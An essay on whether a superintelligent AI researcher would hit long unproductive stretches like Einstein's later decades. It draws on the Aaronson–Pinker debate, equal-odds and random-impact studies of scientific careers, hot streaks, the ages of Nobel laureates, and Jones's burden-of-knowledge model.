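# Would a superintelligent researcher stall as great human scientists do?

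## The claim that even geniuses stall

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this definition, which included scientific creativity, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). People who expect such a system usually expect it to do a great deal of science very quickly. The history of science gives some reason to doubt this, because highly gifted researchers have gone for decades without an important result. The usual example is Albert Einstein, who spent roughly his last thirty years looking for a unified theory of physics and never found one. Some writers infer that a superintelligence would get stuck too. Others answer that Einstein got stuck for human reasons, such as age or stubbornness, which a machine might not share.

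### A thousand years of Einstein

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, asked readers to imagine an AI that thinks whatever Einstein would think, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later, since the ten years between the two theories, divided by a thousand, is about three and a half days. In a year, it would do a thousand years of thinking, all at Einstein's peak.

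Aaronson was arguing with the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker, who held that "superintelligence" doesn't refer to any coherent quantity. Instead of defining the term, Aaronson gave an example that almost anyone would call superintelligent. It rests on the modest assumption that the mind is a computation, in which case a computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, and then run the simulation faster. The simulated Einstein has a comfortable study, can talk with living physicists and can propose experiments, though it runs so fast that the wait for results feels very long. It also never grows old, which removes one possible cause of stalling.

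Pinker replied in the same post that speed is not quality. Einstein was not a genius in every field, he said, mentioning Einstein's resistance to quantum physics and his proposal of a world government as the only way to avoid self-destruction. A machine that produced such pronouncements in seconds would not strike anyone as superintelligent. Pinker also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold faster search hardly matters. Suppose, for example, that each extra binary digit in the description of a theory doubles the number of candidates. If a machine that checks candidates one by one can exhaust every theory up to 100 digits long, a machine a thousand times faster can exhaust those up to about 110 digits in the same time, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Finally, Pinker said that the world sets the rate at which data accumulate,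 since somebody still has to build the accelerators and run the clinical trials.

John Lawrence Aspden objected in the comments that a search a thousand times faster finishes a thousand times sooner. He and Pinker are both right, because the faster search solves problems already within reach a thousand times sooner but extends that reach by ten digits.

Aaronson had a better answer to the exponential point, calling it a "switcheroo" because nobody had proposed a blind search through all theories. The simulation has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that space by construction, and is then sped up. This answers the objection as Pinker put it, but leaves open how long Einstein's particular shortcuts would keep producing discoveries. Aaronson allowed that Einstein, with a thousand years and all of modern knowledge, might produce little more than he did in life, but he considered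 this a radical view that shouldn't be assumed without an argument.

Under Aaronson's post, the computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. Sped up a thousandfold, Davis wrote, this man would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. Davis doubted that Einstein was a thousand times more intelligent than this man, or even that he would have beaten him on an IQ test. So speed does not multiply whatever made Einstein exceptional, and nobody can say with confidence how much more a sped-up Einstein would have discovered after 1915.

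In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) had made a similar point, that a dog's mind run at high speed would probably not produce one human insight in a thousand years of thought. He called a merely fast mind "weakly superhuman" and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At the millionfold speed in his example, three weeks would be more than 57,000 years for that mind, so it could still do a lot of work before burning out.

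Zahavy (2026) raises a version of the same worry about actual AI systems in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind. He argues that generative AI has mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and is quickly mastering deduction (formal proof), but lacks a mechanism for abduction (forming a new explanatory hypothesis). His test case is general relativity, which Einstein reached with very little observational data. If Zahavy is right, faster deduction from the old axioms would never have produced the new ones. This would seriously limit the systems he describes, but not Aaronson's simulation, which has whatever Einstein used to arrive at the new axioms.

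### Seventy-six Einstein-years

Davis was arguing from intuition. In *Einstein-Years*, a post on his blog 4gravitons, the physicist Matt von Hippel (2022) pointed out that the 76 years Einstein actually lived provide some evidence. Einstein wrote the papers of 1905 and, a decade later, developed general relativity. He went on to explore what that theory could do and posed challenges that deepened other physicists' understanding of quantum mechanics. He then spent decades on the unified theory. Von Hippel knows of no useful progress from that work and has never seen anyone cite it.

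Von Hippel's explanation is that even a genius is suited only to certain problems. Einstein had the right background, temperament and interests for one set of problems, and each success equipped him for the next. Eventually the line of work his experience had prepared him for proved fruitless. Von Hippel suspects that any genius given a thousand years would reach a point where the state of knowledge no longer suited even that person's breadth. He does not blame old age, because he thinks that, apart from real dementia, older physicists are not much worse at thinking than younger ones.

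This evidence is one theorist's reading of one life. It cannot show what a tireless Einstein would have done with the physics of 1975 or 2025, because the real Einstein died before then. But it weakens Aaronson's extrapolation, because the last part of Einstein's record suggests the opposite.

von Hippel then gives up most of the ground himself. A century of Einstein would not have found the Standard Model, the present theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity, but a century of physicists did find it. An AI that simulated a whole population of scientists, with new geniuses appearing as the years pass, would escape his objection. It would cost far more to build, which does not matter to an argument about what is possible. Aaronson had said much the same to Davis: he never meant to rely on a lone genius, and one could speed up an entire community of great thinkers. So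 the two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests at first. A single mind with a single history may well run dry. A changing population of minds has a much better chance of containing somebody whom the next problem suits.

Researchers have since proposed to run something like the thought experiment. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported in February 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had suggested training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) set out a fuller procedure in *The Einstein Test*. An expert committee picks a historical breakthrough that the candidate system has not seen, and the system gets a curated dataset of everything known up to that point and nothing later. They admit that such a dataset is hard to prepare. A pass would answer Zahavy, but it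 would be little evidence about stalling, because the test ends at the breakthrough and Einstein's trouble started after his.

### The argument in premises

Stripped of Einstein, the case for stalling runs as follows.

1. Even the greatest scientists stall.
2. They stall because of the nature of research, and not because of human weaknesses.
3. A superintelligence would do the same research.
4. So a superintelligence would stall as well.

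Few people would dispute that great scientists stall. The claim that a superintelligence would do the same research is only roughly right, since it might pick other problems or divide the work differently, but it would face the same universe and the same mathematics. The argument that it would stall too therefore depends almost entirely on why scientists stall. If the reason is that nobody has made the decisive measurement, a superintelligence would also stall, at least until somebody made it. That conclusion doesn't follow if scientists stall because they age, become famous or get attached to a bad idea.

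A biography rarely shows which of these happened. Einstein may have spent his last decades on the wrong idea, or his problem may have been impossible to solve with the evidence of the time. Other physicists made great progress in those years, so physics as a whole had not stalled. Yet the problem he chose, bringing gravity and the other forces into one theory, still has no confirmed solution. Von Hippel's explanation, a mismatch between one mind's training and the current state of a field, is neither a defect of the mind nor a property of nature, and a second mind with different training can make up for it.

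Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) takes the view most opposed to the claim about causes. He writes that human brain power is arguably the chief factor limiting how fast civilisation develops. If so, progress is slow mainly because researchers' brain power is limited, and better brains would fix that.

Another possible limit is the organisation of science, rather than brains or nature. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argued that researchers cannot take in most of what their colleagues publish, so adding more researchers adds almost nothing. By the commenter's own count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Another participant replied that the figures would look the same if earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, or if people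 were failing to recognise recent ones. That reply seems right, and it applies to most of this debate, because a decline in discoveries does not by itself show what caused it. Each proposed cause needs to be tested separately for how much stalling it explains and whether it would still affect a researcher that was not human.

### Dry spells, diminishing returns and roadblocks

The word "stall" covers several things that call for different remedies.

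A dry spell is a long period in which an active researcher produces no result of lasting importance. Einstein's last decades are an example. The term doesn't imply a particular cause, which could be bad luck, a bad idea or an impossible problem.

Diminishing returns set in when each further unit of effort or ability yields less progress than the one before. A physicist in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* described this in research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the first experiment, which won a Nobel Prize, researchers put the material on a substrate and attached a few wires. Some years later, a publishable paper might require two graphene sheets with a layer of boron nitride between them, wires in exact positions, and every surface perfectly smooth. Research continued, but each result took more effort. Better tools can offset this increase. Works in Progress' *Scientific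 slowdown is not inevitable* compares this to oil drilling, in which the drills get bigger as the wells get deeper.

A roadblock is an obstacle that more effort of the same kind does not remove. Before 1919, for example, physicists did not know whether the Sun bends starlight by the amount that general relativity predicts. More calculation could not answer the question, so astronomers had to photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse.

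A discovery that took a long time may have been possible sooner. Mateus Araújo, another of Aaronson's commenters, argued that the theoretical basis for special relativity was complete by 1862, so a superintelligence could have found it 43 years before Einstein did. This is speculative, and it leaves out the failed attempts in the 1880s to detect the ether, which shaped the problem Einstein inherited. But if Araújo is even partly right, then for some of those years physicists already had the data they needed and lacked only someone able to work out the theory.

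### Speed, number and quality

An AI can exceed a human researcher in three ways. The guide to Bostrom's chapter compares them to the ways a baker might improve, by baking a cake faster, making more cakes or making better ones.

A system with a speed advantage does what a human does in less time. In a passage from his 2014 book, reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom imagines a simulated brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

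Running many copies gives a number advantage, since a thousand copies could test a thousand candidate materials on paper at once. The gain depends on whether the task splits into parts and how much communication slows the copies down. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Copies of a single mind also share its blind spots, so a thousand identical Einsteins might all choose the unified theory, whereas the population von Hippel has in mind contains different people.

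A quality advantage means better ideas per unit of thought. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson describes an AI that exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. Such an AI might see in existing data an answer that human physicists would need another experiment to find. Quality is the hardest of the advantages to measure. It is also the one that Pinker's exponential argument doesn't rule out, because he said that finding the few promising regions among all possible theories depends on the quality of an intelligence.

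### What it would mean to be exempt

The question of whether a superintelligence would stall can be read in at least three ways, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different versions of it.

The strongest claim is that a superintelligent researcher would never stall on any problem. Hardly anything in the exchange supports this. A single question that only measurement can answer is enough to refute it, and even Aaronson's simulated Einstein has to wait for its experiments.

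A weaker reading is that the system would stall for less calendar time. At a thousand times the speed, thirty barren years of Einstein's thought would last eleven days. Davis remarked that if someone replayed all of human history at a thousand times its speed, everything would happen a thousand times as fast, and asked what that would prove. It may prove nothing about the nature of genius, but people living at the ordinary pace would barely notice an eleven-day stall. The speedup shortens only the time spent thinking, since an experiment that takes a year still takes a year.

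On the remaining reading, the system does stall, but only at a far higher level than any human has reached. It might make the discoveries that human science would have made over the next several centuries, then slow down for the same reasons that human scientists do now. Speed alone may not get it that far. By Pinker's arithmetic, a blind search that runs a thousand times faster reaches theories only ten binary digits longer, and getting much further requires better shortcuts.

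## How chance alone produces dry spells

Chance alone can produce a long gap between important results. If every paper a scientist writes has the same small chance of becoming important, some scientists will go for decades without an important one, even though nothing has changed in them or in their field. A biographer will probably still attribute such a gap to something like age or a bad idea. So it helps to know how long the gaps would be if luck were the only cause.

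### Equal odds for every paper

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton studied the output of eminent creators for two decades and formulated the equal-odds rule. The rule, as *Not Quite Equal Odds* defines it, is that the number of successful ideas is proportional to the number of ideas a person generates. For a scientist, this means each paper has roughly the same chance of being a hit (a result of lasting importance), whether it comes early or late in the career. Productive years contain more hits because they contain more papers, but the share of papers that are hits (the hit ratio) stays about the same.

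In *Scientific Creativity*, Simonton explains that hits are rare because a creative idea has to do well on three criteria. He multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so an idea that fails on one criterion is not creative. If one idea in five satisfies each criterion, and the criteria are independent, only one in 125 satisfies all three. Simonton concludes that a scientist who wants more creative ideas has to risk proportionately more uncreative ones.

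In its usual form, the rule allows scientists to have different hit ratios. *Strict Equal Odds* (2020) compares this with a stricter version in which everyone has the same one. Even if each paper had only a 1% chance of being a hit, about one in thirteen scientists who wrote eight papers would have a hit. Gregor Mendel, who published only eight papers, is therefore weak evidence against the idea that the most creative people are also the most prolific, though Hambrick (1998) mentions him as a counterexample in a summary of Simonton's work.

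Suppose a scientist publishes five papers a year and each has a 1% chance of being a hit. The average wait for a hit is 100 papers, or 20 years. The chance of going ten years without one is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%, and for thirty years it is still 22%. Past failures don't change the next paper's chance, so a scientist who has just gone ten years without a hit must still wait another 20 on average.

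A chance of 1% is plausible. In *Scientific elite revisited*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2020) assembled the publication lists of 545 Nobel laureates and identified 874 prize-winning papers among 93,394, or just under 1%. The figure for scientists in general must be far lower, since everyone on the list had won the prize.

With these numbers, Einstein's thirty barren years would be unremarkable. But a 1% chance does not fit the Einstein of 1905, who published several papers of lasting importance within months. If his chances had stayed as high as they were that year, thirty barren years would have been almost impossible. Part of the contrast comes from hindsight, because people picked Einstein as their example because of 1905, when his hit ratio was probably higher than usual. Whether the rest could also be luck depends on how steady a scientist's chances are.

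### The random-impact rule

In 2016, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They started with 236,884 physicists who published in the Physical Review journals between 1893 and 2010. Their main results concern the 2,887 with careers of at least 20 years, at least ten papers, and at least one paper every five years. They measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it received within ten years of publication.

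They then looked up where each physicist's most-cited paper came in the sequence of that person's papers. It was equally likely to be any of them, from the first to the last. They called this the random-impact rule and found that it also held in six other disciplines, including biology and economics. Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize in Physics for the first paper he published. The chemist John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

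Most physicists published their most-cited paper within their first two decades, so the timing looks less random when measured in years instead of papers. To find out why, the team kept the years in which each physicist had published but shuffled that physicist's papers among those years. The best papers in these artificial careers came at the same times as in the real ones. So the early peak comes from how many papers physicists write at each stage of their careers, not from a decline in the quality of the papers.

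*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), which Sinatra co-wrote, reports the same rule in other creative occupations. In *And, not or*, a study of quality and quantity in scientific publishing, scrambling the citation counts among each author's papers gave nearly the same result as the real data. Prolific authors have more highly cited papers partly because a larger sample contains more extreme values.

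The random-impact rule describes when a scientist's best paper appears, not how good it is. Even a scientist whose papers are all obscure has a most-cited one. Only 5% of the physicists in the sample had a paper with at least 200 citations after ten years. By a stricter standard, most of the others spent their whole careers in a dry spell.

### Luck multiplied by a personal factor

Sinatra and colleagues first tried to explain careers by luck alone. In their model, every paper by every scientist draws its impact from the same distribution, so scientists differ only in how many papers they write. This is the strict version of equal odds. The model reproduced the random position of the best paper in a career, but it could not explain why the most highly cited papers tend to come from scientists whose other papers also do well.

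The team therefore added a personal factor:

impact = Q × p

Q is fixed for each scientist. The other factor, p, is a random draw for each paper, from a distribution that is the same for everybody. A paper needs both a high Q and a lucky p to have very high impact. The team estimated that p varies more than Q. In the fitted model, a paper one standard deviation luckier than usual gets about 2.6 times the usual citations, while a scientist one standard deviation better than usual gets about 1.6 times.

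"Luck" here covers everything that differs between one paper and the next by the same person, including how promising the problem was. Sinatra and colleagues estimate Q from a person's average, so a steady talent for choosing good projects would count as part of Q. They found no correlation between Q and p, but this doesn't show that the best physicists were no better than others at choosing projects. In this model, a researcher who could reliably recognise a promising project in advance would have a very high Q rather than better luck.

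Q hardly changes over a career. For 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the team calculated Q separately from the first and second halves of their work. In 95% of cases, the difference was no larger than chance would produce. Decades of experience apparently gave these physicists more draws without improving them, so a thousand years of practice might not make a simulated Einstein more creative.

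In the model, a scientist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best of them to get about 30 citations, while one with a Q of 10 can expect about 250. Doubling the number of papers raises either figure by roughly a fifth, which is about 7 citations in the first case and over 50 in the second, so writing more is a poor way for an ordinary scientist to catch up with a great one.

Q matters even more when the standard of success is fixed. With the fitted values, a paper by a physicist with a Q of 5 has about a 0.2% chance of reaching 200 citations, compared with about 1.6% for a physicist with a Q of 10. Doubling the number of papers doubles the expected number of hits, but doubling Q multiplies it by almost eight, because hits lie in the thin upper tail of the distribution, where a small shift greatly changes the chance of a hit.

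Simpler models leave out this effect. In the basic Poisson model (a standard description of rare events) that *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* reviews, the chance of a success is the product of a constant for the field, the person's ability and the length of the period, so doubling the ability has the same effect as doubling the time. If the Q model is closer to the truth, an AI whose ideas were better by some factor would have far shorter dry spells than one that worked faster by the same factor. But a thousandfold increase in output may be easier to get than a doubling of Q, and it would still produce many more hits.

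### Hot streaks

If Q were constant, each paper would be an independent draw, and a hit would not make the next paper any more likely to be a hit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, found that hits cluster more than they would by chance. They studied artists, film directors and scientists, and confirmed that a person's three best works could each fall anywhere in the career. But a scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to come back to back as in careers whose order the team had shuffled. A run of 20 papers above the scientist's own median was about 20 times as likely as in the shuffled careers.

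This is consistent with the random-impact rule. If a town has one storm a month, lasting several days and starting on no particular date, the wettest day of the month is as likely to be the 3rd as the 23rd. But the second-wettest day is probably next to it, since both probably belong to the same storm. Similarly, a scientist's best papers tend to come from one good period, which can start at any point in the sequence of papers.

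To find such periods, Liu and colleagues smoothed each career with a moving average over five works, or over a tenth of the career if that was longer. They then fitted a step function, which stays at a baseline, jumps to a higher level and later drops back. They allowed up to three such steps but penalised each additional one. A raised stretch counted as a hot streak if it lasted at least five works and exceeded the baseline by more than the usual fluctuations of the smoothed series.

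| | Artists | Film directors | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careers | 3,480 | 6,233 | 20,040 |
| Measure of success | Auction price | IMDb rating | Citations after ten years |
| Share with at least one hot streak | 91% | 82% | 90% |
| Share of these with exactly one | 64% | 80% | 68% |
| Most common length | 5.7 years | 5.2 years | 3.7 years |
| Median length | 7.3 years | 7.0 years | 4.8 years |

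During a hot streak, people produced better work but no more of it than usual. Afterwards, the quality returned to about its earlier level. The team also tried curves that rise or fall gradually, but only the sudden step matched the real careers. The team did not establish what causes a streak.

The 90% figure depends on where the team set the threshold. Smoothing pure noise also produces high stretches, so some of the streaks are probably accidents. Liu and colleagues report that their model fits better than a constant baseline even after a penalty for its extra parameters, but the comparison with shuffled careers is stronger evidence because it does not depend on this way of identifying a streak.

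Streaks make dry spells longer. In their simulated scientific careers, Liu and colleagues raised the typical citation count by a factor of about 2.7 during a streak. With the spread they assumed, if 1% of a scientist's ordinary papers are cited enough to count as hits, 6% of the papers in a streak are. In a 25-year career with five papers a year and one five-year streak, the 25 papers in the streak would contain 1.5 hits on average, and the other 100 would contain one. A decade outside the streak would have a 60% chance of containing no hits, compared with about 36% if the same number of hits were spread evenly over the career.

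A scientist whose streak comes early will therefore seem to stall afterwards, although they have only gone back to normal. Einstein's career looks roughly like this. Calling the decade up to general relativity a hot streak describes the pattern without explaining it, but it makes the later drought less mysterious, because most scientists return to their baseline.

### Nobel laureates

Even laureates have few hot streaks, though they have more than most scientists. Using the same method, Li and colleagues found that laureates averaged 1.71 hot streaks before the prize, while most scientists have one. They also give a figure of 1.93, which apparently covers whole careers. The laureates' streaks lasted longer too, most commonly about 5.2 years, with a median of eight.

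Of the prize-winning works, 88% fell within hot streaks. They were only about 1.42 times as likely to do so as random papers, which implies that the streaks contained about 62% of the papers. Prize-winning papers also tended to come early, partly because the committee does not give posthumous prizes, which favours people who made their discovery young. Once Li and colleagues removed the prize-winning papers, the most-cited of the rest followed the random-impact rule.

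Li and colleagues compared 177 of the laureates with 3,540 scientists who had started in the same year and discipline. In the first five years of their careers, the future laureates published an average of 11.15 papers, against 6.59 for the others. Their papers were over six times as likely to be among the 1% most cited in their field and year.

The definition of a hit determines how much of a laureate's dry spell luck can explain. Shortly before the prize, about 17% of the laureates' papers were in the top 1%. A laureate who kept up this rate while publishing five papers a year would have about a 16% chance of going two years without such a paper, but only a 1 in 11,000 chance of going ten, so a gap that long probably has some cause other than bad luck. If only prize-winning work counts, at about 1% of papers, a decade without a hit is again more likely than not.

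### What citations leave out

All of these studies of scientists use citations, and Dashun Wang co-authored the three large ones, so the evidence is less independent than it looks. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, argues that differences in Q could arise without differences in talent. Earlier work on misprints that spread between reference lists suggested that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. In one case, a made-up reference in a publisher's template for conference papers collected 400 citations.

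Simkin simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each, who were more likely to copy a citation if the cited author was already well known. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. Simkin estimates a 0.2% chance that any scientist would have three papers on that list if citations were purely random. Q may therefore partly measure fame. Simkin also claims that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated one of their curves for the luck-only model. When Simkin corrected the method and applied it to the simulated data, the Q model still fitted better, but by a much smaller margin.

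Citations also miss some great work. Of 97 recent Nobel laureates, only 45 were among the 6,000 most-cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not in the top 100,000. Still, Simkin points out that winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in mathematics, are far more common among highly cited mathematicians than chance would predict. Sinatra and colleagues found that Q identified Nobel laureates better than total citations did.

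Some of the luck in these models is therefore luck in getting noticed. A correct proof is a discovery even if nobody cites it for ten years, so dry spells in discovery could be shorter than dry spells in citations. They could also be longer where fame keeps an old scientist's ordinary papers well cited. The waiting-time calculation still applies because it works for any definition of a hit, as long as someone can estimate the chance per attempt.

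### Five thousand papers a year

Suppose an AI writes 5,000 papers a year, a thousand times as many as the scientist in the earlier example, and each still has a 1% chance of being a hit. The average wait for a hit is still 100 papers, but the AI writes that many in about a week. The probability of a month without a hit is about 1.5%, and a decade without one is practically impossible.

Chance affects such an AI too, since it fails as often per attempt as the human does, but people waiting for its results would hardly notice the failures. They might have more trouble with the output, because the AI would write 4,950 other papers a year along with its 50 hits, and a person or a machine would have to tell them apart. Waiting ten years for citations to identify the hits would lose most of the advantage.

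On this point the equal-odds rule supports Aaronson against von Hippel. If each paper always had the same odds of success, an Einstein who worked for a thousand years would make many more great discoveries, with gaps between them. Von Hippel in effect denies that the odds would stay the same, because he thinks a mind eventually runs out of problems that suit it.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which can easily be false for copies of one system. Suppose all 5,000 papers depend on a single assumption that has a 50% chance of being false. If it is false, none of the papers can succeed. If it is true, each has a 2% chance. The average chance per paper is still 1%, but the probability of a year with no successes rises from practically zero to about 50%. Adding more copies would not help, since they would all make the same assumption.

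Human attempts are not fully independent either, as the hot streaks show. A scientist who writes several papers on one good idea gets several hits from it, and decades of papers on one bad idea may amount to a single failed attempt. Einstein's work on the unified theory could be an example. Scientific American's *Why Creativity Is a Numbers Game* reports that, according to Simonton, creative geniuses work on many diverse ideas and projects at once, which would make it less likely that they all fail together.

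An AI could deliberately divide the 5,000 papers equally among ten independent assumptions. If each assumption had the same 50% chance of being false, the probability of an empty year would fall from 50% to about 0.1%. Even then, a researcher this fast could use up the discoveries within its reach, and its remaining papers would no longer each have a 2% chance of a hit.

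## Ageing, fame and the time needed to learn a field

Ageing, fame and the years of study needed before contributing anything new could each make a scientist's dry spells longer than bad luck alone would, by reducing the number of papers they write or each paper's chance of success. An AI seems likely to avoid all three, although this is less clear for learning than for ageing or fame.

### The age of Nobel laureates

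The physicists Einstein and Paul Dirac both suggested that physicists were finished as researchers by thirty, though Einstein was 36 when he completed general relativity. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, the economists Jones and Weinberg (2011) tested this idea by working out how old 525 Nobel laureates were when they did their prize-winning work.

| Mean age at the prize-winning work | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine |
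|---|---|---|---|
| Work done before 1905 | 36.9 | 36.1 | 37.6 |
| Work done after 1985 | 50.3 | 46.3 | 45.0 |
| Whole period | 37.2 | 40.2 | 39.9 |

The mean age of discovery in physics rose by more than 13 years. Before 1905, 60% of the physics laureates had done their work by 40, and by 2000 only 19% had. The ageing of the brain alone should not produce such a shift, because human brains cannot have changed much in a century. Fixed differences between the three fields account for about 2.5% of the variation in age, while changes within each field over time account for about 12.3%. Most of the rest is variation between individuals.

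Physics also moved in the opposite direction for a while. The share of laureates who did their prize-winning work by 40 rose to 78% in 1934 before it fell. The rise coincided with the development of quantum mechanics. Werner Heisenberg developed his version of the theory at 23, and Dirac and Wolfgang Pauli did their prize-winning work at about 25. Biology doesn't explain why physicists peaked earlier for three decades and then much later.

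Jones and Weinberg suggest that theory and training matter more. Theorists did their prize-winning work about 4.4 years earlier than experimenters, and each extra year of age at the highest degree was associated with doing that work about 0.3 years later. In physics, both theoretical work and early doctorates became more common while quantum mechanics was being developed and less common afterwards. Jones and Weinberg do not claim to have identified the causes, and theory cannot be the whole explanation, because young physicists became more common and then less common even when theorists and experimenters are counted separately.

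Biology may still limit the later part of a career. Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that great innovators have become less productive when young but have not made up for it by producing more after middle age, so their productive years have shrunk. If longer training had only postponed careers, those years would have moved later without getting shorter. Declining ability could be the reason, but so could retirement rules or administrative work.

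The results of Sinatra and colleagues suggest that older physicists write fewer papers, but that the papers are no worse. An AI that never tires would therefore gain productive years, but there is little reason to think its ideas would improve just because it didn't age.

### After the Fields Medal

Fame is harder to study than age, because people who become famous were already unusual. The Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, offers a fairly good test, since it goes to mathematicians no older than about 40, who have much of their careers ahead. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2015) compared the winners with similarly brilliant contenders. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, after which the winners' output declined. Age alone cannot explain this, because the contenders were getting older too.

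The winners had started to work on unfamiliar topics. *Prizes and Productivity*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research institute, attributes about half of the decline to this change. A mathematician who changes fields has to learn the new one, and then needs more time to write each paper in it. The other half might come from things like invitations, committee work or a weaker need to prove oneself. The end of a hot streak is a less likely cause, because the scientists studied by Liu and colleagues wrote no more papers during a streak than outside it, though mathematicians may differ.

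The half of the decline that comes from changing topics looks more like a deliberate risk than a loss. A young mathematician who wants the medal has good reason to stay with problems that yield results quickly, and a winner no longer has that reason. But the risk is only worthwhile if the new work is better. A medallist who writes a quarter fewer papers will produce fewer hits overall unless each paper's chance of being a hit rises by at least a third. A count of papers can't show whether this happened. Borjas and Doran also caution that other prizes may have different effects, since the Fields Medal comes unusually early in a career.

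An AI does not collect honours, and a success would not change its working habits unless its developers chose to change them. If it can learn a new field faster than the medallists, it could also try one with less time at risk. But its developers would still decide what it works on, and they may prefer quick and visible results. Research with today's AI tools tends in that direction. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others. AI adoption was also associated with a 4.6% reduction in the range of topics studied, as work moved towards areas with plenty of data. These were human scientists with human careers, so the finding is better evidence about incentives than about what an AI would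 choose.

### The burden of knowledge

The medallists needed time to learn an unfamiliar field, and every newcomer to research must do the same on a larger scale. The burden of knowledge is the growing amount that a newcomer must learn before reaching the frontier of a field. The term comes from *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones 2008, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009).

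Jones starts from the fact that people are born knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited rate. An education, unlike a factory, can't be transferred to someone else. As discoveries accumulate, each generation therefore starts further from the frontier of knowledge. Its members can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can learn a smaller part of the field, in which case they need colleagues who know the other parts.

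Jones illustrates this with the invention of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he may have been the only person in the world who could do it.

In Jones's model, the knowledge behind an area such as aircraft forms a circle, and each researcher learns one arc of it:

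breadth = amount learned ÷ depth of the field

team size = 1 ÷ breadth, rounded up

Suppose that learning everything relevant to building aircraft takes ten years, and each engineer studies for five. Each then knows half of the field, and two engineers can build an aircraft together. A generation later, the whole field takes twenty years to learn, and engineers study for six. Each now knows only 30% of it, a smaller share than their predecessors knew despite the extra year of study, so building an aircraft takes a team of four.

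A team does not fully make up for this. In the model, ideas occur to individuals, and someone who knows less has fewer things to combine. Colleagues can help carry out an idea, but some ideas never occur to anyone because no one person knows all the relevant facts.

To test the theory, Jones used American patents and looked up inventors' birth dates on a public website. He found the changes he expected:

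- The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. This covers people who first appeared in the data after 1985, between the ages of 25 and 35.
- Inventors working alone became about 6% less likely per decade to change fields between one patent and the next, which Jones takes as a sign of narrower expertise.
- The average team grew from 1.73 inventors in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999, and team size rose in all 36 technological categories.

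The evidence on age is the weakest of these. Jones obtained birth dates for about 56,000 inventors, only 7.5% of US inventors. The sample was not random, because it included only people who had received at least one patent without having already assigned the rights to an employer.

Longer training alone might only mean that universities had become slower. Jones replies that people who study for longer should know more fields, yet inventors were specialising more narrowly. It is hard to explain why people would learn more but in fewer fields unless there is more to learn. This is a good argument, though it relies on inventors' moves between patent categories to measure what they know.

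Jones was surprised to find that people did not start inventing noticeably later in deeper fields, although those fields had larger teams and more specialised inventors. He measured a field's depth by counting the earlier patents behind each new one, including the patents those had cited in turn. In 31 of the 36 categories, the average age at first invention was about 29. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices had 1.41, even though their inventors started at about the same age.

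Jones explains this by how people choose careers. If one field required far more study for the same income, fewer people would enter it, and those who did would face less competition. In the model, people move between fields until the rewards are equal, and they end up studying equally long in all of them. In fields with more to learn, people therefore specialise more narrowly rather than start work later.

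Jones suggests that a scientific revolution might also shrink the burden by simplifying what newcomers have to know, and quantum mechanics may have done this for a time. Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination because he knew little about classical electromagnetism, but this hardly held him back. Jones and Weinberg found that leading physics papers of the period cited unusually recent work. Established physicists also turned to newer papers, so the change did not come only from young people entering the field.

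### A researcher that has read everything

Jones also mentions passing on knowledge faster as an escape, but expects human physiology to limit it. This limit does not apply to software, and the premise that nobody can hand over an education is false for such a system. Once one model has learned organic chemistry, its owner can copy it a thousand times, and every copy knows the subject.

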